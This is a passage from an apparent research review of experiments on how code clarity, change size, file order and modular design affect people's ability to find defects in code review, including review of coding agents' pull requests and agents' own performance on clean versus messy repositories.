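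The two measures had a moderate correlation in confusing snippets (0.47) and almost none in clean ones (0.05). The researchers also built a tool that flags regions of high perplexity. It found 64% of the known confusing patterns, but it flagged nearly as many regions in clean snippets (112) as in confusing ones (115). Some of the flagged regions in clean snippets may confuse people too, since perplexity there also correlated with the brain signal.

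Models often correctly read code that people misread. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) tested how well ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot and Gemini predicted the output of C++ code with and without nine patterns that can confuse people, plus one specific to C++. Unclear operator precedence and increments inside expressions both mislead people, but neither measurably hurt any of the models' predictions. Numbers in an unexpected base did hurt predictions, with ChatGPT getting five of five right without the pattern and two of five with it. When asked to explain the code in words, the models were 100% accurate for almost every pattern.

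The researchers tested only five samples per pattern, which is very few. They also used the free versions of the products, so stronger models may do better. The result is still a reason not to use AI reviewers as a substitute for testing code on people. An agent that reads `V1 = V2++` correctly every time can't tell from its own success that a human reviewer might misread it. However, the models reliably removed most of the patterns when asked, so a team could have an agent rewrite them before a person reviews the change. Patterns that depended on the surrounding code, such as a variable reused for a second purpose, were harder to remove.

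### Whether legibility scores predict understanding

Teams cannot run an experiment on every pull request, so many use automatic scores. How well these scores reflect human understanding depends partly on what their designers compared them with. *On the Importance and Shortcomings of Code Readability Metrics* (Holst and Dobslaw, 2021) describes an influential early model for which 120 people rated 100 snippets, averaging about seven lines each, from 1 to 5. The raters did not have to show that they understood the code, so the model predicts only whether people will call code readable.

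Studies in this field often rely on people's opinions of code, and nine of those that Oliveira and colleagues reviewed used nothing else. Borg and colleagues cite the same kind of evidence for CodeHealth, whose scores agree with human judgements of maintainability. This agreement does not show that people make fewer mistakes with higher-scoring code, which would need a separate test.

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) compared 121 measures of the code, its documentation and its readers with 444 evaluations by 63 developers. None of the measures, including those for readability and complexity, captured how well people understood the code. Combining them helped somewhat, but not enough for practical use.

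In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) pooled about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets from earlier experiments. People took longer over code with a higher cognitive complexity score and rated it as harder to understand, but the results for correct answers were mixed. A team could therefore use the score to estimate how long a review will take, but a low score is weak evidence that the reviewer will understand the code correctly.

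Scores can also miss improvements that programmers think they have made. Holst and Dobslaw describe research on code changes that programmers said improved readability or reduced complexity. Two leading readability models and an older complexity measure did not adequately detect the improvements, and in a similar study some readability scores fell after such a change. Holst and Dobslaw then rewrote parts of an open-source program in a style whose supporters consider it easier to read. The new version scored as less complex but also less readable.

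Showing reviewers a score can also bias their judgment, an effect known as anchoring. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2021) showed people a comprehensibility score next to a piece of code. The score strongly shifted their own ratings of how understandable the code was, but it did not seem to change how quickly or correctly they answered questions about the code.

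A "Healthy" badge on an agent's pull request could therefore make reviewers think they understand the code when they don't, and approve a flaw they would otherwise have questioned. The experiment measured ratings of code, not decisions to approve it, so the size of this risk is unknown. Teams could avoid most of the risk by hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. This would also keep the score from biasing the judgements used to validate it, since developers tend to agree with a score they have already seen.

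### Short snippets, students and no reason for suspicion

Most of these experiments use code far smaller than a real change. The C snippets averaged four lines and the Java snippets in the main experiment on descriptive names had 27, while the median review that Baum and colleagues logged covered 11.5 files. Small snippets let researchers isolate one feature, but a reader can remember most of a 27-line class. If readable code helps by reducing how much people must remember, these experiments may understate its benefit in a large repository. They could also overstate it, because reviewers of a large change can miss a flaw for many reasons besides a confusing line.

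Many participants were students, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. Experienced developers may know the confusing parts of a language better, and so may gain less from readable code. But in the experiment on descriptive names, they were the group that clearly benefited.

The tasks also differ from code review. Someone predicting a program's output only needs to work out what it does, while a reviewer has to compare that with what it should do. A person could correctly trace which sessions `remove_expired_sessions` deletes and not notice that they were the wrong ones, because nobody had asked them to check. In the experiments on finding defects, people knew that each snippet contained a defect, so they could keep looking until they found it. Because the set included no correct snippets, the researchers could not measure false positives.

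People asked to predict a program's output also have a reason to follow every line that affects it, whereas reviewers can choose what to skip. These experiments therefore cannot show whether clear names lead people to skip code that contains a flaw.

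## Review experiments on layout, names and the size of a change

Few experiments have compared how many planted bugs reviewers find in clean and messy versions of the same code. One is Albayrak and Davenport's *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections* (2010), in which 88 first-year students reviewed about 100 lines of Java. The students found fewer bugs when the indentation was bad, but bad names made no clear difference. Later experiments, mostly with working developers, have varied the size of the change under review, whether it mixes unrelated work, and the order in which the reviewer sees its files.

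### Bad indentation and bad names

All four versions of the students' program contained the same six functional defects. One version had no other defects. Another also had ten naming defects (names that were meaningless or broke conventions), a third had ten indentation defects, and the last had six naming defects and four indentation defects. Each student inspected one version with a checklist, after a lecture on how to use it.

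| Version | Students | Functional defects found (of 6) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23 | 2.22 | 5.61 |
| Bad names | 22 | 2.32 | 4.73 |
| Bad indentation | 19 | 1.79 | 4.74 |
| Both | 24 | 1.63 | 6.96 |

The two groups with good indentation found about 38% of the functional defects on average, and the two with bad indentation found about 28%. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.042, so a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if indentation had no effect). The same comparison for names shows no significant difference (p = 0.812). The rate at which students found functional defects did not differ significantly between the versions.

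Albayrak and Davenport also report that having both problems raised false positives by 47%. That figure compares the version with both problems to the bad-names version, which had the fewest false positives. Compared with the clean version, the rise is about 24%. Oddly, students also reported more false positives in clean code than in code with one kind of style problem. The checklist may explain this, because it included naming and indentation defects as well as functional ones. Students with the clean version had no style defects to find, and some may have reported sound lines instead.

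The checklist may also have affected the result, because it gave students with a messy version 16 defects to report instead of 6. They may have found fewer bugs because they were busy noting bad indentation. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because students with the bad-names version had just as many style defects to report, yet they found as many bugs as students with clean code.

A larger problem is that the assignment was not fully random, because the researchers seated students by course section and some students did not turn up. If one section was slightly stronger than another, that alone could produce a difference as small as the one for indentation. The students had also never inspected code before.

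Even if the indentation result is correct, it has limited value for overseeing agents, because a formatting tool can fix indentation before anyone reads the code. Names are harder to fix automatically. The lack of an effect from naming defects agrees with the experiments by Scanniello and colleagues, in which abbreviated names did not stop people from fixing faults. But some of the naming defects only broke a convention, so the names may still have been clear.

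### One pull request or two

A change can be hard to follow even when every line in it is clear, for example because it combines two unrelated pieces of work. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* tested this on 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students. Participants first added three features to the program, a small Java version of an arcade game, so that they would know the code.

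The participants then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files. One part of the change gave an enemy new behaviour. The other was a refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, and moved a method from each enemy's class into a shared parent class. Half of the participants received both parts in one pull request, and half received them as two separate pull requests. The researchers had planted three functional defects.

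Separating the changes did not help people find the defects. The 14 reviewers with the combined pull request found 20 of a possible 42, and the 14 with separate ones found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). Both groups took about 14 minutes and understood the purpose of the change equally well.

The two groups did differ in false positives, with six in the combined group and one in the other (p = 0.03). This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared several outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard correction for just the three kinds of comment they counted would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

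In screen recordings, reviewers with separate pull requests more often opened other classes that the change used or affected, which may explain the difference. One reviewer with the combined version wrongly complained that only one class used a certain method. Opening the other classes in the same hierarchy would have shown that they used it too.

The clearer presentation seems to have led reviewers to read more of the surrounding code, which is some evidence against the concern that clarity makes them read less. However, only one researcher annotated the recordings. A well-divided change also differs from a well-named function in that it does not give the reviewer a summary to rely on instead of the code.

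Agents could divide the changes themselves. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026) tests whether coding agents can regroup a finished patch into a series of commits that produce the same final code. If they can do this reliably, a team can get more focused changes without first cleaning up its repository.

### Large changes and limited memory

The size of the change has the clearest effect on defect detection. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small and two large changes to an open-source text editor they had never worked on. The researchers asked them to look only for functional defects, most of which were planted.

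The small change had 31 lines in two files and three defects. The two large changes had seven files each. One had 490 lines and nine defects, and the other had 233 lines and ten defects. On average, reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large changes.

Different changes contain different defects, so the researchers also compared one type that appeared in both the small change and one of the large ones. In the small change, it looked like this:

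```java
void columnMoved(int from, int to)

columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());
```

The method takes the old position first and the new one second, but the call passes them in the opposite order. Each line looks reasonable on its own, so the reviewer has to compare the two to notice the swap. In the small change, 76% of reviewers noticed it. The large change contained two such swaps, and reviewers found each one between 32% and 40% of the time.

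Tiredness seems to explain little of the difference, even though the small review always came first. Reviewers found the swaps in the large change about as often when it was their second review as when it was their third.

Reviewers also spent much less time on each line of the large changes. They spent about 16 seconds a line on the 31-line change (about 8.5 minutes in total), compared with about 7 seconds a line on one large change and 3 on the other. They may therefore have missed more defects in the large changes because they read faster, rather than because the changes were too big to keep in mind.

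Baum and colleagues partly tested the explanation that large changes overload working memory. 45 participants took a test in which they memorised letters while doing arithmetic. If the explanation is right, the performance of people with low scores should drop the most when they move from a small change to a large one. The data showed no clear sign of this.

Working memory did seem to matter for delocalised defects, such as the swapped arguments. People with higher scores tended to find more of them, with a rank correlation of 0.24 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). For all other defects, the correlation was −0.01. Some high scorers still found few delocalised defects. The number people found correlated more strongly with the time they spent on the reviews (0.44).

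The memory argument for clean code should therefore apply mainly to defects that reviewers can find only by combining several pieces of code. Clean code should help less with a wrong comparison inside a single condition, which reviewers can see without remembering any other code.

People also often use this kind of study to support the advice to keep changes small, but it compared different changes rather than the same change before and after splitting. An experiment that split a single change found no gain in detection, although the combined version was only about 100 lines and may already have been manageable.

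Splitting a change also doesn't give reviewers more time. At the pace of the small review, they would have needed about 64 minutes to read the 233-line change, but they spent 27. In 27 minutes they would have read about 42% of it. If they found 59% of the defects in that part, they would have caught about a quarter of the total, less than the 35% they caught by reading everything faster. This is a rough estimate, since the small review was also a warm-up and probably slower than usual. But it suggests that smaller pull requests help only if the team gives reviewers enough time for all of them.

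Reviewers found about 16 defects an hour in the small change and 9 an hour in the large ones. This difference does not settle the question, because the small change also had more defects per line to find. It had about one for every 10 lines, while the large changes had one for every 23 and one for every 54.

Half of the 92 people who completed at least the small review did not finish or did not meet the inclusion criteria. Those who dropped out during the large reviews had less practice and had done worse on the small one, so the 35% figure for large changes may be too high for ordinary reviewers. But it could also be too low, because participants did not know the program and real reviewers usually do.

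### The order in which people read a change

Baum and colleagues also varied the order of the code in the large changes. Some reviewers saw related parts next to each other, for example a method followed by the code that calls it, while others saw them scattered. The median reviewer found 10.1 defects an hour when related parts were together and 7.0 when they were scattered. Reviewers differed so much that this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.26).

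The gap was largest for the 11 people with lower memory scores who saw whole files in a good order for one change and a bad order for the other. They found a median of 10.1 defects an hour with the good order and 5.3 with the bad order (p = 0.054). In another comparison, which mixed parts of different files, the average was slightly higher with the worse order. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but they got 50 and split them into three groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

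In a simpler experiment, *First Come First Served* found that a defect's position in the list of files can greatly affect whether reviewers find it. The 106 participants reviewed a five-file change with one defect in the first file and another in the last. For about half of them, the researchers renamed these two files so that they swapped places in the alphabetical list. The researchers did not tell participants about the planted defects.

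One of the defects was in code that calculates a discount. According to the comment above it, customers at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code checks for levels above 2, which leaves out level 2. When the file came first, 34 of 56 people found the defect (61%). When it came last, 18 of 50 did (36%). The often-repeated 64% comes from this result and is the drop in the odds of finding the defect, not in the share of people who found it.

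The other defect was a missing `break` statement, which made the program run an unintended extra step when calculating a shipping cost. The share of reviewers who found it was 52% when its file came first and 43% when it came last. This difference is not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that every defect is harder to find in the last file. File position may have mattered more for the discount mistake because reviewers could see it only by comparing the code with its comment, and people may stop making such comparisons as they get tired.

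Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most did not think a file's position had affected them, so asking reviewers whether they read everything equally carefully is unlikely to reveal the problem.

Comments in real projects show a similar pattern. In the same paper's analysis of 219,476 pull requests, files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines and for test files. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) found the same in reviews of IntelliJ IDEA, a large commercial code editor, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

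Fewer comments do not necessarily mean more missed bugs. *Does Order Matter?* looked for missed bugs directly, in 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects. It counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request to change the file fixed a bug in it. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a missed bug, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth position, but position explains very little of which files had bugs.

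The same study complicates the advice to keep changes small. Files in pull requests of two or three files had a missed-bug rate above 60%, while the rate for pull requests with ten files was 35.1%. For pull requests with more than 20 files, it was over 59%. The researchers suggest that reviewers of very small changes may see too little context. Another possible explanation is that developers use small pull requests for urgent repairs to code that already has many problems.

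The measure of bugs is also crude. It relies on words such as "fix" and "error" in the description of the later change, and that change may have repaired a bug that was there before the review. The study also counted only files that somebody changed again. I trust the experiment by Baum and colleagues more on whether people miss defects in larger changes, because the researchers knew which defects were there.

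Each extra file in a change lowers the odds that any given file gets a review comment by about 8.7%. Ten extra files would lower them by about 60%.

### The change or the code around it

On these results, a team that wants reviewers to catch more mistakes should probably look first at the size and order of the changes they receive. The gap in detection between small and large changes was 24 percentage points overall and about 40 for swapped arguments, and moving one defect to the end of the list lowered its detection rate by 25 points. Bad indentation lowered students' results by about 10 points. This ranking is tentative because the numbers come from different people reviewing different code.

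Clear surrounding code also had little chance to help reviewers in these experiments. Baum and colleagues chose changes that reviewers could judge without seeing the rest of the program, and did not let them open it. The change in *First Come First Served* did not belong to any real project. The students had only the program they were inspecting. Only the developers reviewing the arcade game could look through the whole repository, and the surrounding code was the same for all of them.

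Reviewers do use surrounding code in practice. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analysed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing function, file or other item outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the automatic method used to find these references misses many of them. In one case, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer recommended a function from a file the agent had not touched.

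The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository. The pattern was similar for pull requests by people, so it does not seem specific to agents' work. A reviewer who names a function elsewhere must have known about it or found it. Clear code might make it easier to find, but the study did not measure how clear the repositories' code was.

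There is also evidence that knowing the surrounding code helps reviewers. Farrag cites earlier research in which modules had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. Good names and structure might partly make up for missing expertise. But experts may also differ in other ways, such as being given better-maintained modules, so this research is only a reason to run the experiment.

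The structure of the existing code can also affect the size of the change. If an agent changed how characters are stored in Parnas's index program, the diff would be much smaller in the version that uses information hiding. An experiment that showed everyone the same diff would miss this benefit. Dividing code too finely could have the opposite effect, by spreading one edit over many short files, some of them at the end of the file list.

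### What newer studies add

Recent work covers parts of this question but has not repeated these experiments on code changes made by agents. The study by Singh and colleagues suggests that code complexity also matters.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, the experiment with AI labels, people had written all of the code. The 32 reviewers spent longer looking at code labelled as AI-generated, up to 60% longer when it was more complex, but their eye movements did not suggest that they read it more thoroughly. The researchers did not count the faults they found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

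The same paper describes an earlier eye-tracking study in which reviewers spent less time looking at code with less nesting. Their total review time did not depend on whether the code was correct. If this holds for agents' pull requests, cleaner code would speed up reviews of both correct and flawed changes, and a quick review would not indicate that the change was safe.

Studies of real changes by agents can usually measure only whether somebody merged them. Farrag cites a 2026 analysis in which every agent's larger pull requests were less likely to be merged than its smaller ones. Reviewers may have found more flaws in the larger ones, but they may also have rejected changes they did not have time to check.

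*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) describes a planned experiment that would measure detection more directly. Developers will review agent-generated changes, and the study will record the defects they find, their false positives, their review time and whether they were right to accept each change. Some will see only the diff, while others will also get the prompt, a short explanation of the agent's reasoning or the full record of its session. This should show whether explanations help people catch an agent's mistakes, but the study won't compare clean and messy versions of the code.

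## Modular code and defects spread across files

Modular code may make delocalised defects, which are spread across different parts of the code, more common because it separates related pieces of logic. In *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000) studied which defects people found hardest to detect in object-oriented code, where each class combines data with the methods that work on it. Many of the hardest defects were delocalised, and the researchers argued that the main features of object-oriented programming are likely to make delocalisation worse.

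### What a reader must look up to judge one method

Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, a doctoral thesis covering this experiment and two later ones, uses the following Java method as an example. It should report whether a library system has a registered user with a given email address. With some names and the layout changed, it reads:

```java
boolean isRegistered(String email) {
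  boolean match = false;
  for (int k = 0; k < users.size() && !match; k++) {
    Person p = (Person) users.elementAt(k);
    if (p.getEmail().equals(email))
      match = false;
  }
  return match;
}
```

To judge this short method, the reader has to look in four other places. The list `users` is a `Vector`, a type from Java's standard library, so the reader needs to look up what `elementAt` returns. It returns a general object, and `(Person)` tells Java to treat that object as a person. The program fails if the object is anything else, so the reader should check the code that adds users to the list. They then need the `Person` class to see what type `getEmail` returns, and that type's definition of `equals`. For text, `equals` compares the characters, but some other types inherit a version that only checks whether two references point to the same object.

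The second `match = false` in the method should be `match = true`. A reviewer can see this mistake and reject the method without reading any other code. But to approve the corrected version, they must either look up the other code or trust that it does what its names suggest.

Another method from the same system has a defect that really is delocalised. It should delete reservations whose date has passed, and it contains this line:

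```java
if (today.after((Reservation)reservations.elementAt(i)))
```

The line compares today's date with a reservation instead of with the reservation's date. Java accepts this because `after` takes any object. But `after` returns false for anything that is not a calendar date, so the method never deletes a reservation. To notice the problem, a reader has to know what `after` expects, what the list contains and that `Reservation` has a separate method for getting the date. Half of the 18 students who had this defect in their code found it.

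### Which defects students missed

These students took part in the first of Dunsmore's experiments. The analysis includes 41 of the 47 third-year computer science students in the class. The students had already designed and coded their own versions of the library system. They had up to two hours to inspect about 200 lines of new code on paper, reading in whatever way they liked. Dunsmore divided them into two groups, and each group's code contained ten defects, some planted and some that had arisen naturally.

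The share of students who found a given defect ranged from 0% to 100%. Dunsmore marks nine of the 20 defects as needing information from outside the 200 lines. The averages below give each defect equal weight.

| | Defects | Found by 74% or more | Found by 33% to 67% | Found by nobody | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delocalised | 9 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 51% |
| Local | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 76% |

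The gap depends heavily on one defect, a loop that deleted items from a list while stepping through it. The loop was in both groups' code, and nobody noticed the defect. Without it, the average for delocalised defects rises to 65%, only 11 points below the average for local ones.

Students did well on three of the delocalised defects, which they could suspect without following the code through several classes. Two conflicted with the class diagram and with what students knew about libraries, and students could guess the third from the method it was in. No more than half of the students found any one of the other six.

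Short methods did not by themselves make defects hard to find. Between 83% and 94% of students found each of the three defects in methods of at most four lines. A defect can also be hard to find when all the relevant code is in one class. Only six of 18 students noticed that a call to the method that deletes old reservations came several lines too early. Most of those six found it late in the inspection, probably because they were reading from top to bottom and the called method appears further down.

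Dunsmore also surveyed 13 software professionals. Twelve said that problems came from defects whose relevant information was spread across several classes, and none chose defects contained in one method. One respondent wrote that when methods are simple, "complexity resurfaces in interactions between objects". The survey is weak confirmation because the sample is very small and the answer options came from the experiment's own categories.

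### Reading methods as a remedy

If people miss delocalised defects because they do not follow references to other code, telling them to follow those references should help. Dunsmore tested this in an experiment with 64 students, 53 of whom were included in the analysis. The students inspected two extensions to a hotel booking system, each about 200 lines long. Half of the planted defects were delocalised.

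The students inspected one extension in their own way. Two weeks later, they inspected the other systematically. They started with the code that depended least on other code, followed outside references until they understood them, and wrote a short description of what each method did. An accurate description of `isRegistered` would make the mistake obvious, because the method returns false whether or not the address matches a user.

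The systematic method made little difference to the total number of defects found. In one extension, students found an average of 3.9 of 13 defects with it and 3.4 without it. In the other, the averages were 3.4 of 10 with it and 3.0 without it. Both differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51 and p = 0.37). The students always used the systematic method second, so practice could also explain a small improvement.

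The reading method may have changed which defects readers found. Everyone reading freely missed the same three delocalised defects, while between 12% and 32% of systematic readers found each of them. But only 32% of systematic readers noticed a call that passed values in the wrong order, compared with 75% of those reading freely.

Eight of the nine students with the lowest scores in the first inspection did better with the systematic method. Of the twelve with the highest scores, eight did about as well as before and four did notably worse. Dunsmore suggests that the method helps weaker readers but may hold back stronger ones. However, people with an extreme score on one test usually score closer to the average on the next, so this pattern could appear even if the method had no effect.

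Looking up the relevant Java documentation was often not enough either. For most defects, no more than a quarter of the students who consulted it found the defect. A reader may open the right page and still not notice that the code conflicts with it.

The last of the three experiments compared three reading methods on an airline booking system with 14 defects, eight of them delocalised. Each group had 23 students. One group used a checklist with questions such as whether each method in the code matched its specification. Another used a revised version of the systematic reading method. The third followed use cases, which describe how someone uses the system. For example, they traced what happened when a customer cancelled a booking and checked that each class responded correctly.

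| Reading method | Defects found (of 14) | False positives | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.3 | 3.4 | 72 |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 3.2 | 77 |
| Use cases | 5.7 | 2.9 | 82 |

The difference in defects found is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level (p = 0.088). The delocalised defects no longer clustered among the hardest to find but were spread more evenly across the range of difficulty. All three methods may have helped reviewers find them, but the experiment had no comparison group that read without a set method. It also used different code and defects from the earlier experiments, so the delocalised defects may have been easier to find.

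In *The Significance of Participant Experience when Evaluating Software Inspection Techniques* (McMeekin, von Konsky and colleagues, 2009), 36 students and 26 professionals inspected the airline code using a checklist or one of two use-case methods. The choice of method made no significant difference in either group, but experience did. Professionals found an average of 4.4 to 5.6 defects, depending on the method, and students found 1.7 to 3.4.

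By these averages, professionals found about 33% of the delocalised defects and 40% of the others, while students found about 20% and 21%. Delocalised defects were therefore only slightly harder to find in this program. The large gap in the library experiment may be due in large part to the particular defects in it.

A more basic weakness is that nobody in these experiments read a non-modular version of the same program. The experiments can show which defects people miss in object-oriented code, but not that the division into classes made those defects hard to find. If the library system had been one long program, students might have missed the reservation mistake just as often because they had to find it among hundreds of other lines. Dunsmore notes that well-modularised programs without classes also have delocalised defects, but argues that object-oriented features make the problem worse.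 Testing that claim would require comparing how people read the same program written with and without those features.

### One controlling class or several cooperating ones

Arisholm and Sjøberg (2004) compared two designs of the same program in *Evaluating the effect of a delegated versus centralized control style*, but they asked people to change the code instead of reviewing it. The program controls a coffee machine and has about 400 lines of Java. Both versions have long, descriptive names, a similar coding style and a similar amount of commenting, so they differ mainly in structure.

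In the centralised design, a class called `FrontPanel` holds the price and ingredients of every drink, coordinates payment and operates the dispensers. In the delegated design, `FrontPanel` calls a `Product` to make the drink, and the product has a `Recipe` that controls what the dispensers release. Arisholm's lecture slides about the research, *Experiments on Object-Oriented Analysis and Design*, list seven classes for the centralised version and twelve for the delegated one. The slides also quote two software design experts who prefer the delegated style, one of whom warns that even a typo in the central class could damage many modules.

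The participants were 99 professional consultants (31 junior, 32 intermediate and 36 senior) and 59 students. The researchers randomly assigned people at each level to one of the designs, so that 78 worked on the centralised version and 80 on the delegated one. Everyone first made the same change to an unrelated program, which let the researchers adjust for differences in skill. The participants then made several changes to the coffee-machine program, such as adding a coin-return button.

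Senior consultants worked faster with the delegated design. Undergraduates and junior consultants had serious trouble understanding it and did far better with the centralised one. Across all participants, the delegated design took more time on average and led to more defects.

*The Effect of Task Order on the Maintainability of Object-Oriented Software* (Wang and Arisholm, 2007) reports how the 59 students did on the last task, which was to let customers choose their own mix of ingredients. After adjustment for skill, 69% of those with the centralised design made the change correctly, compared with 25% of those with the delegated design. Another 66 students at a different university did the earlier tasks in the opposite order, starting with the hardest. Their success rates on the last task were 18% with the centralised design and 8% with the delegated design. The time needed for a correct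 solution did not differ significantly between the designs.

Arisholm's explanation is that novices follow the program step by step in their heads, which is harder when each step is in a different class. Wang and Arisholm add that experienced programmers may recognise structures from other systems, and so have less to work out.

The results also limit what Dunsmore's experiments can show about professional reviewers, since all of his readers were students. In *The Price of Using Students*, Sjøberg and Bergersen (2018) cite the coffee-machine experiment as an example of a technique that helps only the most skilled developers. They warn that researchers who test only low- to medium-skilled participants could recommend the wrong technique to industry. A team that has junior developers review agents' code may therefore need simpler structure than a team of senior reviewers. Arisholm and Sjøberg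 similarly argue that senior consultants' "expert" designs may be too complex for less skilled colleagues to maintain, and an agent that imitates expert style could cause the same problem.

To make a delegated design easier to work with without merging its classes, Arisholm's slides recommend extensive diagrams and pair programming, especially for novices. Both take effort, and somebody has to keep the diagrams accurate as agents change the code.

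The experiment is only indirect evidence about review, because someone adding a coin-return button has to work out where the new code belongs, while a reviewer looks for faults in a finished change. The program was also small enough to read in full. In a large system, a single controlling class could have thousands of lines, and the centralised design might lose its advantage even for novices. Researchers could test review directly by planting the same faults in both coffee-machine programs and asking people to find them.

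### When splitting code helps

Modular code saves a reviewer work when they can rely on a module's contract, which specifies what the module does for the code that uses it. Otherwise, they have to read the module's code too, and splitting the program into modules has moved that code further from the line they are checking.

The Law of Demeter, a design rule that Dunsmore discusses, tells programmers to call methods only on closely related objects. Instead of getting the customer from a reservation and then the email address from the customer, a program might call `reservation.getContactEmail()`. Dunsmore objects that this moves the work to another method without reducing what a reader has to understand. That is true for a reader who needs to check everything, but one with good reason to trust `getContactEmail` doesn't need to read its code.

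The contract also has to be precise enough for a reviewer to spot the mistake. Dunsmore describes a method that cancels a video reservation for a given person and date. Under its specification, only the year, month and day matter. But the method searches with a library function that also compares hours, minutes and seconds, so it can fail to find a reservation made for the right day. The time of day doesn't appear in the method's code, so a reviewer who knows only that the method "cancels a reservation" has little reason to check how it compares dates.

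Tests can check such a contract without anyone reading the library code. One test could reserve a video for 9 o'clock and then try to cancel it using the same date but a time of 10 o'clock. Another could add a reservation from last week and check that the system deletes it, which would expose the faulty date comparison that half of the students missed. Adding two expired reservations in a row would expose the loop error that nobody found, because the loop skips the item after each one it deletes. The reviewer still has to judge whether the tests cover the important parts of the contract, but that may be easier than following the code through four classes.

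A compiler can enforce part of the contract. The date mistake would not have compiled if `after` had accepted only dates instead of any object. Newer features of Java let programmers declare that a list contains only `Person` objects, so reviewers no longer have to ask one of the questions about `isRegistered`. Modern editors also let reviewers open the other classes more quickly than students reading on paper could. Eight of the professionals in McMeekin and colleagues' experiment said that an editor of this kind would have simplified the inspection, though they would still have had to work out which classes to open.

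A contract's usefulness also depends on who wrote it and what they based it on. Dunsmore's students wrote their descriptions from the code, so a careful description of `isRegistered` would include its mistake. An agent that describes what it meant to write would probably say the method returns true for registered users, and a reviewer who relied on that description would miss the error. Agents' descriptions and tests are therefore most useful when someone else has checked them or when they existed before the change.

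On this reasoning, splitting code into modules should help most when an agent changes the inside of one module and existing tests cover all the behavior that other code relies on. The reviewer can then concentrate on that module. If the agent changes that behavior, for example by making reservations depend on the time as well as the date, the reviewer has to check every piece of code that relies on it. The more widely those pieces are scattered, the easier it is to miss one.

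## Experiments that give agents cleaner or messier code

Splitting code into modules affects the agent that writes a change as well as the person who reviews it. Two main experiments have tested whether AI does better work on code that scores as clean. In one, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used somewhat fewer tokens on cleaner repositories, but its pass rate was no higher. In the other, mid-sized language models broke clean programs less often than messy ones, while the strongest systems showed no clear difference. People did not review the results in either experiment.

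### Six pairs of repositories

Real projects don't come in both a clean and a messy version, so Trivedi and Schmitt had agents write the other version of each project. The agents made three clean private codebases from SonarSource messier and cleaned up three public projects, Genie, CKAN and Commons BCEL. The model under test may have been trained on the public projects, but it can't have been trained on the private ones.

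Three agents worked on degrading a codebase. One got the program and its tests running, another noted which directories were worth degrading, and the third added rule violations. It moved helper functions back into the methods that called them, copied logic, added dead code and sometimes merged files. It reran the tests after each pass, and the researchers' procedure rejected any pass that broke them. The cleaning agent instead worked through SonarQube's list of violations. Many of its edits were small, such as deleting commented-out code, but it also split up some methods of more than 200 lines.

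Degrading a codebase raised its cognitive complexity per thousand lines by 1.2 to 6.4 times. Cleaning lowered it by less than 10%, because splitting a method mostly moves its complexity elsewhere. The original and cleaned versions therefore differ much more in rule violations than in cognitive complexity.

The researchers then prepared 33 tasks, which agents proposed and drafted and the researchers edited by hand. The descriptions specify what the program should do but name no files or functions, so the agent has to find the code to change. Hidden tests check the result only through the program's public interface. A reference solution had to pass these tests in both versions, and the unchanged repository had to fail them.

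Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted each version of each task ten times, for 660 trials in all. It was not told which version it had. Before averaging, the researchers dropped the 9.7% of trials that were more than 50% away from the median for their task and version.

### The same pass rate for slightly fewer tokens

The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on cleaner code and 92.1% on messier code. Across repositories, the pass rate on the cleaner version ranged from 6.5 points lower than on the messier version, for Commons BCEL, to 5 points higher, for CKAN. Because the overall pass rates were above 90%, there was little room for cleaner code to raise them.

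Cleaner code did reduce the agent's token use, by 7.1% for input and 8.5% for output. The agent also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited, and these returns fell in all six repositories. Trivedi and Schmitt interpret them as a sign that the agent was unsure about its earlier edit.

The number of lines edited matters more to a human reviewer than the number of tokens, because people find fewer defects in larger changes. Agents edited only 3.2% fewer lines in the cleaner code, and the effect varied widely between repositories, so cleaner code did not reliably give reviewers less to read.

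The averages combine three types of task. Multi-module tasks need changes in at least two modules, single-region tasks go through one dense method or class, and control tasks are simple jobs in code that is the same in both versions.

| Cleaner code compared with messier | Tasks | Pass rate (points) | Input tokens | Files read | Returns to edited files | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
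| Multi-module | 14 | −2.6 | −10.7% | −0.6% | −50.8% | +2.2% |
| Single-region | 13 | +0.1 | +1.8% | +11.2% | −20.2% | −9.3% |
| Control | 6 | 0.0 | +3.8% | +2.0% | −75.0% | +12.0% |

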